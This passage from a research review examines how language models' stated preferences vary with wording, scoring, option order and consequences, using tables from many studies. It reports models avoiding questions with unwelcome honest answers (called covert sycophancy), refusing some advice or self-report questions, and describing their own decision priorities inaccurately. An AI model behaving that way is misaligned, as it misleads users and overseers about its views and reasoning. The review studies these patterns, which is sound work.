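The scoring probably explains part of this. If a value appears in one of ten arguments in random order, its average position is 5.5. If it appears in three of them, the average position of its first appearance is 2.75. A broad value such as respect, which fits many arguments, would therefore look like a high priority even if the model ordered its arguments at random. The tasks also differ, since one format requires choosing what to do and the other requires listing considerations. Nair and Wang show that a ranking from short answers poorly predicts which values these models raise first in a longer text, but the result is weaker evidence that the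 models' preferences change with length.

### How much of the variation is scoring error

The strongest objection to the literature on prompt sensitivity is that bad scoring produces much of the sensitivity it reports. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with right answers, using 12 prompt templates. They first scored the answers with conventional, rigid methods, either comparing the probabilities of the answer options or extracting the answer from the text by fixed rules. Then they had a language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

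Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points under rigid scoring and about half a point under the judge. The rankings of four open-weight models were also much more consistent across templates under the judge, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, where the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method. Most of the instability on ARC-Challenge therefore came from the scoring.

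Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Human annotators checked a sample of the replies, and for 73% of the questions they judged the replies to all 12 templates either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the verdict depended on the template, which would matter to someone who wanted to know what a model prefers in a particular case.

Preference studies are open to the same scoring errors. Many use the probabilities for the first token, but *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that these may not match the written reply, which might begin "My answer is". Some models also put most of their probability on "A" with a space in front of it, which is a separate token from "A" alone. Shen and colleagues found that reading the wrong token could change the recorded answer to more than half of the questions.

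Suppose a model picks option A in 90 of 100 replies to one wording. Under another wording, a strict program finds 60 choices of A, 10 of B and 30 replies it can't read. If the researcher divides by all 100 replies, the second wording seems to lower the share choosing A by 30 points. A judge might find that 27 of those 30 replies also chose A, which would reduce the difference to 3 points. But if the program had read every reply correctly and found 60 choices of A and 40 of B, the difference would still be 30 points after a judge read the replies.

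Hua and colleagues' argument does not extend to that second case. When a question has a right answer, a flexible judge can recognise that two replies that look different are both correct, but a reply that chooses history and one that chooses maths express different preferences under any reading. Mahajan and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies in all their conditions, and the results still depended heavily on the options. Other studies also found position bias and fixed-letter answers in replies that a program can easily read.

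A judge scoring preferences also has no correct answer to compare each reply with. The annotators in Hua and colleagues' study did, and they rarely disagreed. Two people who rated 100 of the written answers about human rights for Samway and colleagues gave the same rating only 56% of the time, though 95% of their ratings were within one point of each other. If a model writes that a curfew is acceptable provided it is short, judges may disagree about whether this is conditional support or neutrality, so a flexible judge can remove one kind of scoring error but introduce another.

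Shen and colleagues come closest to testing the objection on questions without right answers. They compared first-token probabilities, the probabilities of the complete answer and answers extracted from generated text. The extracted answers were not consistently more stable across prompt styles than the first-token probabilities. But the extraction looked for an option label in the required format, and any reply without a valid option was counted as divided equally among all the options. The study therefore did not test a flexible judge.

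A direct test would collect written replies to many paraphrases of the same preference questions and score them with both a strict program and a judge. People would then check the replies on which the two disagreed and correct the scores. Any remaining variation between wordings would come from changes in what the model chose.

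## Tests of whether there is one preference to average

Researchers who average a model's choices over many prompts usually assume that the model has one ranking of the options and that wording and chance only add noise. They can test this by checking whether the choices are *transitive*, meaning that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No single ranking can describe choices that break this rule.

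### What one ranking implies

Because a model's answers vary, the rule has to apply to probabilities. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick A over C at least half of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the first two figures, which is 70%. In symbols, if $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least 0.5, then

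$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

If A is further above C than above B, the choice between A and C should be at least as clear as the choice between A and B. A Bradley–Terry model would predict that A is chosen over C 78% of the time.

| How often A beats C | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | holds | holds |
| 65% | holds | fails by 5 points |
| 40% | fails | fails by 30 points |

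In the last row the choices form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

Transitivity is easier to refute than to confirm. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for violations, so a study may find none only because it has too little data.

### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. In the two tasks with correct answers, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers tested all 1,225 pairs in each task in both orders and under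 four prompts, which used two similar wordings, each with and without a role such as professional comedian.

For each set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the strong condition. They then simulated data from a single noisy ranking to see how large a shortfall would arise by chance. For the simulation, they scored each item by its average win rate and assumed only that a larger gap in scores never makes the higher-scored item less likely to win. This is an approximation, but it doesn't rely on the exact Bradley–Terry curve.

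The real shortfalls were larger than chance would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Mixing different prompts can create such cycles, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The violations remained, so they arise even when a model answers the same wording every time. The typical excess of violations over chance was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities, which was still statistically significant.

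The labels may explain part of the excess. In the published procedure, the program draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every prompt, order and repeat. If a model tends to choose the letter A over the letter Q, all its answers about a pair with those labels shift in the same direction, while its answers about pairs with other letters shift differently. These shifts could break transitivity even with a fixed prompt and order. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for label effects but did not run it.

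A model with a single ranking can also fail the strong condition if some options are noisier than others. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4. The language model then picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 69% and A over C 84%. The last figure is 15 points too low for the strong condition, although there is only one ranking. But this kind of utility model cannot produce a cycle, so cases like the athlete and the old woman are stronger evidence against a single ranking than the average shortfall is.

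### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and draws one each time it answers. This can produce cycles. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that a group of consistent voters can produce the same kind of cycle.

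Their mixture model allows up to five orderings. The probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that use ordering $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and effectively chooses at random.

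The effective number of orderings summarises each fit. It is 2 when two orderings are equally common and about 1.4 when they are split 90–10.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
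| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly, meaning the fitting algorithm had not settled reliably on an answer. The values close to 5 are also doubtful, because 5 was the maximum and the method recovered five orderings less accurately than smaller numbers when Chawla and colleagues tested it on simulated data.

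The effective number is 1.00 in eight of the 28 fits, although the same models violated the strong condition on those tasks under every prompt and order. Something other than multiple orderings must have caused those violations, perhaps unequal noise or the labels.

Predicting unseen choices is a better test of the mixture. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted each statistical model to the rest and predicted the missing choices. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities. Random letters cannot explain these gains, because their effect on one pair does not help to predict the choice on another.

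The comparison did not include a single ranking with a separate variance for each item, which might predict just as well in some cases. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one, but this could just reflect uncertainty about Denver. Chawla and colleagues describe the results on factual tasks as confusion about particular items and apply the idea of plural values only to the subjective tasks. But the same statistical pattern appears in both, so finding several orderings does not establish that a model has several sets of values.

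*Correlated noise* is another possible cause, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish it from a mixture. Suppose a model makes pairwise choices among a trip to Paris, the same trip with $10 added, and a trip to Rome. It nearly always takes the extra $10 when both trips are to Paris, but it is evenly split between Paris and Rome, and adding $10 to the Paris trip hardly changes that. The strong condition requires it to choose Paris with $10 over Rome nearly every time. The condition fails because any uncertainty about Paris affects both Paris options equally and cancels out when the model compares those two.

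### An average that matches neither ordering

If a model has several orderings, their average can be misleading. In this invented example, a model chooses between writing a poem, answering a history question and solving a maths problem. Half of its answers follow the order poem, history, maths, and the other half follow the reverse. The table gives the percentage of answers that favour the first task in each pair.

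| Pair | Poem-first ordering | Maths-first ordering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| History or poem | 45 | 95 | 70 |
| History or maths | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| Poem or maths | 96 | 4 | 50 |

On average, history beats each alternative 70% of the time, so it appears to be the model's favourite, with the other two tied, even though neither ordering puts history first. The averages also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits them exactly. Passing both tests therefore does not prove that there is only one preference.

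The 70% is still a correct estimate of how often the model picks history over the poem. But it doesn't measure the strength of one preference that every user encounters, because someone who asks once gets an answer from only one of the two orderings.

A single mean over paraphrases also hides whether the wordings agreed, so researchers should publish the result for every pair under every prompt. Even those results may not reveal a mixture of preference orderings. A model that draws a new ordering for each answer could choose one option in a pair 70% of the time under every wording, so low variance across wordings is not evidence of a single ordering.

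A further test is to ask the model many times to rank all three tasks in a single reply. If it ranks them by picking a favourite and then choosing between the other two, the model in the example would put history in the middle about 52% of the time. A model with one ranking and the same average choices would do so about 32% of the time. A hundred replies would usually be enough to distinguish the two models.

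Researchers can also check for cycles before they publish a ranking. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) planned this check for a study in which eight models compared 200 films. They counted the cycles and compared the count with those from two simulations, one based on coin tosses and the other on the fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

### Choices that no mixture can explain

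A mixture of orderings cannot produce every pattern of choices. If A beats B in 90% of answers and B beats C in 90%, at least 80% of the orderings must have A above B and B above C. A therefore has to beat C at least 80% of the time, however many orderings there are. The general condition is

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for this. The models judged which of two wrongs was worse, such as cruelty to an animal or disloyalty to a country. The researchers paired seven kinds of wrong, which made 21 pairs, at six levels of severity. They analysed the two orders of presentation separately, so the five models gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They read the probabilities directly from the models instead of counting repeated answers.

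Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak transitivity, but only 13 were compatible with any mixture of orderings. The 47 failures are evidence against both the mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose as an explanation and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model usually used to score preferences, because choices from either would always pass. But the probabilities have no sampling error, so even a small deviation can count as a failure. Position bias also affected the results, since reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases.

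Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests and produced similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its average but on none of its individual sets. For Gemini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual rankings. Wasson and colleagues report the same for GPT-5.2, but in their detailed results, two of its 12 sets have the same ranking as its average.

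Averaging can produce a pass because it tends to move probabilities towards 50%, and a model that always chooses between two options at random, with equal probability, passes the mixture test. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, saw this effect when 20 models chose between gambles. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 only made the choices more random, but it increased the average number of passes from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. Song and colleagues also averaged over both orders before testing, which may be why their models passed the mixture test more often than the weak transitivity test, the reverse of what Wasson and colleagues found.

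The gambles also provide evidence that models compare options on several dimensions, which is another explanation for the cycles. In one set, the gambles ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone might ignore a small difference in the odds and take the larger prize, but choose the better odds when the difference is large. This rule produces cycles even without noise or a change of ordering. Among 6,000 sets of three gambles, Song and colleagues found 222 cycles in the direction the rule produces and 108 in the opposite direction. The rule may therefore explain some of the cycles, but it cannot explain those in the opposite direction.

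### Asking for the same value in two ways

A model may also have no settled preference and arrive at a different one depending on the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, an August 2026 audit by Ford, Bahk and colleagues, bears on this, though it concerns models' judgments about someone else's preferences. Six models estimated what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, answering 300 questions 15 times each.

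One form of question asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The answers should agree. For example, if the user would pay up to $300 for one room and $420 for a better one, and both cost $200, raising the price of the better room by $120 should make the user indifferent.

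Ford and colleagues compared the two forms for 48 pairs of offers. They also fitted a single set of dollar values to all the answers and measured the remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices.

| Model | Two forms disagree (%) | Forms favour opposite offers (%) | Error, flights (%) | Error, apartments (%) | Error, hotels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
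| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 |

The first two columns count only differences larger than chance would explain. Qwen's answers seem to have varied more between repeats, which makes disagreements harder to detect, and its error for hotels was the largest. Its low figure therefore does not show that it is the most consistent model.

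The models were more consistent when the form stayed the same. Ford and colleagues compared the models' answers to a direct question about two offers with the sum of their answers for two smaller steps between those offers. The two results differed in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but the differences were usually smaller than those between the two forms.

A fixed mixture of preferences cannot explain why the two forms of the question disagree. Suppose a model values the better room at $100 more than the other in half of its answers and $40 more in the rest. Both forms would then give an average difference of $70. The averages can differ only if the form of the question changes the values or how often the model uses each one.

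The models may still have a settled view of the user's preferences and misreport it in one of the formats. Ford and colleagues also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which is doubtful for hotel rooms that cost between $100 and $1,000 a night. A traveller with a firm budget of $400 has a coherent preference but would violate that assumption. Each form also had only one wording, so the effect of the form could be partly due to its wording.

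In another experiment, Song and colleagues found more direct evidence of unsettled preferences by showing 12 models their ten most recent choices before each new one. This should have made little difference to a model with a settled preference, but the average number of gamble sets that satisfied weak transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. For Llama 2 13B, the number of sets that passed the mixture test ranged from 0 to 30, depending only on the order of the questions. Most of these models were small or several years old, so newer ones may be more stable.

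## Comparisons with choices the model must act on

A model could give the same answer to every paraphrase and rank its options without cycles, yet behave differently when its choice has consequences. Its consistent answers might reflect only how it talks about its preferences. To check this, researchers compare models' stated preferences with their behavior in another setting, or require the models to carry out the options they pick.

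### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues took the second approach in three experiments with 20 models from ten companies.

In the first experiment, the model chose between a list of items and a list twice as long. Some lists were tedious, such as temperatures to convert or words to sort alphabetically. Others were creative, such as metaphors or crossword clues to write. In the second, the model chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, which a language model wrote to match the essays that models produced when they could write about anything. In the third, the model chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models weren't told this before they chose.

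For the same amount of output, the models generally chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious than when it wasn't. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that don't reason.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a model disposed to avoid errors would show the same pattern. A temperature conversion can be wrong in a way that a metaphor can't, so a longer list of conversions brings more chances of a mistake. The same doubt applies to other choices between tasks. In *Do LLMs have desires*, an online discussion of a related study, one of that study's researchers suggests that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will perform. Adding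 a task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying one word many times, would help to distinguish tedium aversion from error avoidance.

In the second experiment, nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 tended to avoid ethical judgments, product recommendations, and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a question rated high for an unwelcome answer had about a 14% chance of being chosen over one rated low. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids telling people what they don't want to hear. But each model rated the questions itself, and the models' ratings agreed only moderately, so a high rating may partly reflect a model's reluctance to answer rather than explain it.

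The models' rankings were fairly similar. For a typical pair of models, the correlation was 0.79 across the ten question categories and 0.53 across the nine sectors in the work experiment. Independent random errors wouldn't produce this much agreement, so the choices must partly depend on something the models share. That could be a preference, but all 20 models were also given the same instructions. If a phrase in those instructions favoured thoughtful questions, it could push every model towards choosing them.

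### Correcting for position

Wang and colleagues listed the options in random order, and their correction for position bias assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair in an experiment. The bias did vary greatly between experiments. Mistral Large favoured the second-listed question by about 4 to 1 in one experiment and the first-listed work task by about 62 to 1 in another.

The correction also can't recover information that the bias has hidden, as when Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the work task listed first. Models that always reason, or decide when to reason, had much smaller biases on average.

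Position bias complicates the finding that more capable models are more coherent. To measure coherence, the researchers counted cycles in the models' choices without correcting for position bias. A model that always picks the first-listed option produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because the random order decides every comparison. When the researchers left out the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

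Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include all the models, because a cycle of choices is incoherent whatever causes it. The choices are incoherent, but if a habit of picking the first option causes them, they don't show that the model's preferences about tasks conflict. The paper's finding that more capable models have stronger preferences is better supported, because it uses the corrected scores.

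### What counts as a revealed preference

Wang and colleagues, following experimental economists, reserve the term "revealed preference" for choices with consequences, which excludes Gu and colleagues' scenarios. Experimental economists often make participants bear the consequences of their choices because what people say they would choose differs systematically from what they actually choose.

Defenders of scenario studies can reply that Wang and colleagues themselves define a revealed preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which a model can show in a scenario. Mahajan and colleagues use "revealed" in this wider sense. Defenders can also point out that scenarios can cover decisions nobody could responsibly stage, such as whom a car should hit, and that a model whose job is to give advice writes the same kind of text in a test as in use.

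The difference between the two designs may also be smaller for a model than for a person. A person who chooses a dull task knows what the next hour will be like. A model names its choice before doing any of the work, so having to do the task can affect the choice only through the prompt's instruction to continue.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models would choose differently between the same tasks if they didn't have to do them. If the rankings were the same with and without the work, their objection to hypothetical choices would be much weaker, at least for choices between tasks. If the rankings differed, that would directly support the objection.

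### One set of instructions per experiment

Wang and colleagues used one set of instructions in each experiment. In the first, they told the model to pick a task to complete. In the second, they asked which question it would prefer to answer. In the third, they told it that it would be assigned one of two tasks and that the researchers wanted to know its preference first. They did not repeat the choices with different wording in any experiment, so the published margins of error do not include variance due to wording.

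The largest effects would probably remain if the prompts were reworded. A wording that turned an even choice into a 60–40 one would shift the difference between two options by about 70 points on the Elo scale used in the study, much less than the 310-point aversion to unwelcome truths. But sectors near the middle of the ranking, such as manufacturing and health care, could easily change places.

Repeating the experiment with the same wording would not settle this. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, task scores from three more runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.94 with the original scores, which shows only that random sampling had little effect.

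A reversed question, such as which task the model would rather leave undone, would be a useful check, as would an option to decline both tasks. The test in *Do LLMs have stable preferences* includes an option to do nothing, scored at zero, so a negative score means the model would usually rather skip the task. Without such an option, the scores only show which of two tasks a model prefers, even though it might be disposed to avoid both.

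### Letters, rooms and coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they preferred with what they did. They asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about, using three wordings, and identified its most frequent topics. Then they placed the model in a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters about those topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. Each model saw previews of all the letters before exploring.

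In two of the three conditions, the researchers introduced coins after the model had read four letters. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the favourite room but only 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the reward condition, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average percentage of letters that came from the favourite room, which would be 25% if the letters were split evenly.

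| Model | Free exploration | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 28 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 27 | 19 |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the room with the topics they had named, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4 still preferred its favourite room when another room paid ten times as much, but the evidence for this is weak. In the reward condition, Opus 4 read an average of 3.6 letters in the favourite room and 3.3 in the room with criticism. The sessions varied so much that the standard error of this difference is about 0.9 letters.

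The cost condition is also hard to interpret. The models paid to enter a room, not to read each letter, so 20 coins gave access to all 20 letters. The coins had no other use, and the models finished with well over half of them on average. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend, and that linking coins to entry let the models earn money without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time in the reward condition going in and out of the room that paid the most.

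They argue that all the models would have only collected coins if the letters' content had not mattered. But the models may also have understood the rules differently. Sonnet 4 did not seem to realise that it could stay in a room after paying once, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

The free sessions are better evidence, but the favourite room offered open-ended conversation while the others offered work or criticism, so Opus 4 might have preferred any conversation to those alternatives. A fifth room, with letters about topics Opus 4 had never mentioned, would show whether the topics mattered.

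The topics Opus 4 named also depended on the wording. When invited to talk about anything it liked, it most often mentioned "liminal" (in-between) spaces. When asked what it would *most* like to talk about, it more often mentioned consciousness and understanding. The researchers took topics from the answers to all three wordings, so the favourite room did not depend on a single phrasing.

### A questionnaire with additions

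In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung adapted a 42-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure well-being, including autonomy and purpose in life. They gave it to the three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 70B. Most other models they tried often refused to answer questions about themselves.

Each model rated its agreement with each item in a separate session and completed the questionnaire 20 times. It then did the same with each of five additions to the prompt. Three changed the reply format by asking for a code block, a mathematical symbol after each sentence or a flower emoji after each word. The fourth asked the model to rate an unrelated dialogue first, and the fifth told it to dislike cats. The table shows how much each addition changed the total score, which can range from 42 to 294. Higher scores mean greater reported well-being.

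| Model | Original score | Code block | Symbols | Flowers | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | +26 | +16 | +21 | +21 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | +20 | +2* | +5 | +32 | +28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | +3* | −16 | – | +43 | +26 |
| Hermes 3 | 161 | +4* | +13 | +22 | +7 | −6 |

The asterisks mark the three changes that were not statistically significant. (Sonnet 3.7 refused too many items in the flower version.) Many of the other changes were several times larger than the usual variation between repeats of the original version.

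The questionnaire items kept the same wording, so the additions are not paraphrases in the sense used here, although Tagliabue and Dung describe the prompts as semantically equivalent. The answers depended on the reply format and on irrelevant context, but the experiment did not test synonyms or other rewordings.

The researchers also found that the answers within each version were consistent with one another. They suggest that a model may have several coherent ways of describing itself and that a small change in the prompt can switch it between them. A simpler explanation is that the additions changed how often the models gave neutral answers. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would score 168, and three of the four original scores are within 10 points of that. Such a model would also pass the consistency check, which mainly requires that answers on the same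 theme don't vary too much. The neutrality rate for each version would show whether this happened.

Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether either experiment measured the models' welfare. They trust the questionnaire less than the rooms, where they could compare the models' statements with their behaviour. Even that comparison assumes that the models can report their preferences accurately and that their choices don't just reflect what their training rewarded. The second assumption matters less for model preference as this report defines it.

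### Advice, effort and decisions

Preferences can predict one kind of behaviour but not another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models rank 72 possible donation recipients. In separate sessions, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The advice closely followed the rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models were also more likely to refuse to advise when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

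The rankings were much worse at predicting how well the models performed on tasks. Each model answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the first two, accuracy differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the most and least preferred recipients. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that involved using tools, although they could have missed a small one.

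Advice is an easy test to pass because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. It still matters in practice, since a user who follows the advice gives money to the model's favourite.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, studied effort in more detail. They fitted utility models to seven language models' choices between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. The fitted scores predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. The language models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

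Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could detect differences in effort, because entries written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives, and that misaligned preferences found in this way are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their data well, but the second goes too far if applied to models that make decisions. A conscientious translator does equally good work for every client but may still have a view about which charity deserves a donation. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may similarly lead them to work equally hard whatever the outcome. Such a model could still direct money to the outcome it prefers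 when it makes the decision.

Models can also describe their priorities inaccurately within a single kind of decision. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether hypothetical patients had an illness and let them defer. The right decision depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who cannot defer should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1 in 11.

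When Yamin and colleagues combined the costs that each model reported with its own probability estimates, the result matched only 24–58% of its decisions. Costs inferred from the decisions matched 61–82%. This comparison favours the inferred costs, because they were fitted to the same decisions. But with three options, random guessing would match about a third, so the self-reports of at least one model did worse than chance.

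*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares standard tests of economic preferences with games in which self-interest conflicts with the group's interests. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict choices in the games, while statistical models fitted to one game had some success in the others. This mismatch doesn't prove that the tests measured the wrong thing, because a player's choice in a game also depends on how it expects others to behave and how far ahead it plans. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and decision errors together.

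### What each test can establish

Rewording a question tests the reliability of a model's answers, while comparing them with its actions tests their validity. Agreement between answers and actions is evidence of validity because the two methods tend to have different sources of error. A habit of polite speech could affect the answer to every paraphrase but would be less likely to determine which room a model enters. The evidence is weaker when the two measures are nearly the same question, as with preferences and donation advice.

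A model's preferences can stay stable across changes to the prompt without affecting what it does, and a model can act on choices that are not stable. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of two models changed little when they reworded the question, but Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities of this kind did not affect how well their models wrote. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B started work on the tasks it chose, but its choices depended so heavily on the order of the options that they revealed little about its preferences among the tasks.

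Researchers can run both tests in one experiment without collecting more answers. For example, they could write ten versions of the instructions and randomly assign one to each of the 900 pairs of questions. A random half of the prompts could ask only for a choice, and the other half could also require an answer to the chosen question. The utility model would need extra terms for wording and for the requirement to answer, like the one it already has for position. A single model would make only about 90 choices per wording, so its results would be rough, but all 20 models together would make about 1,800. That would be enough to tell whether the aversion to unwelcome truths depends on the wording, and whether it remains when the model doesn't have to answer.
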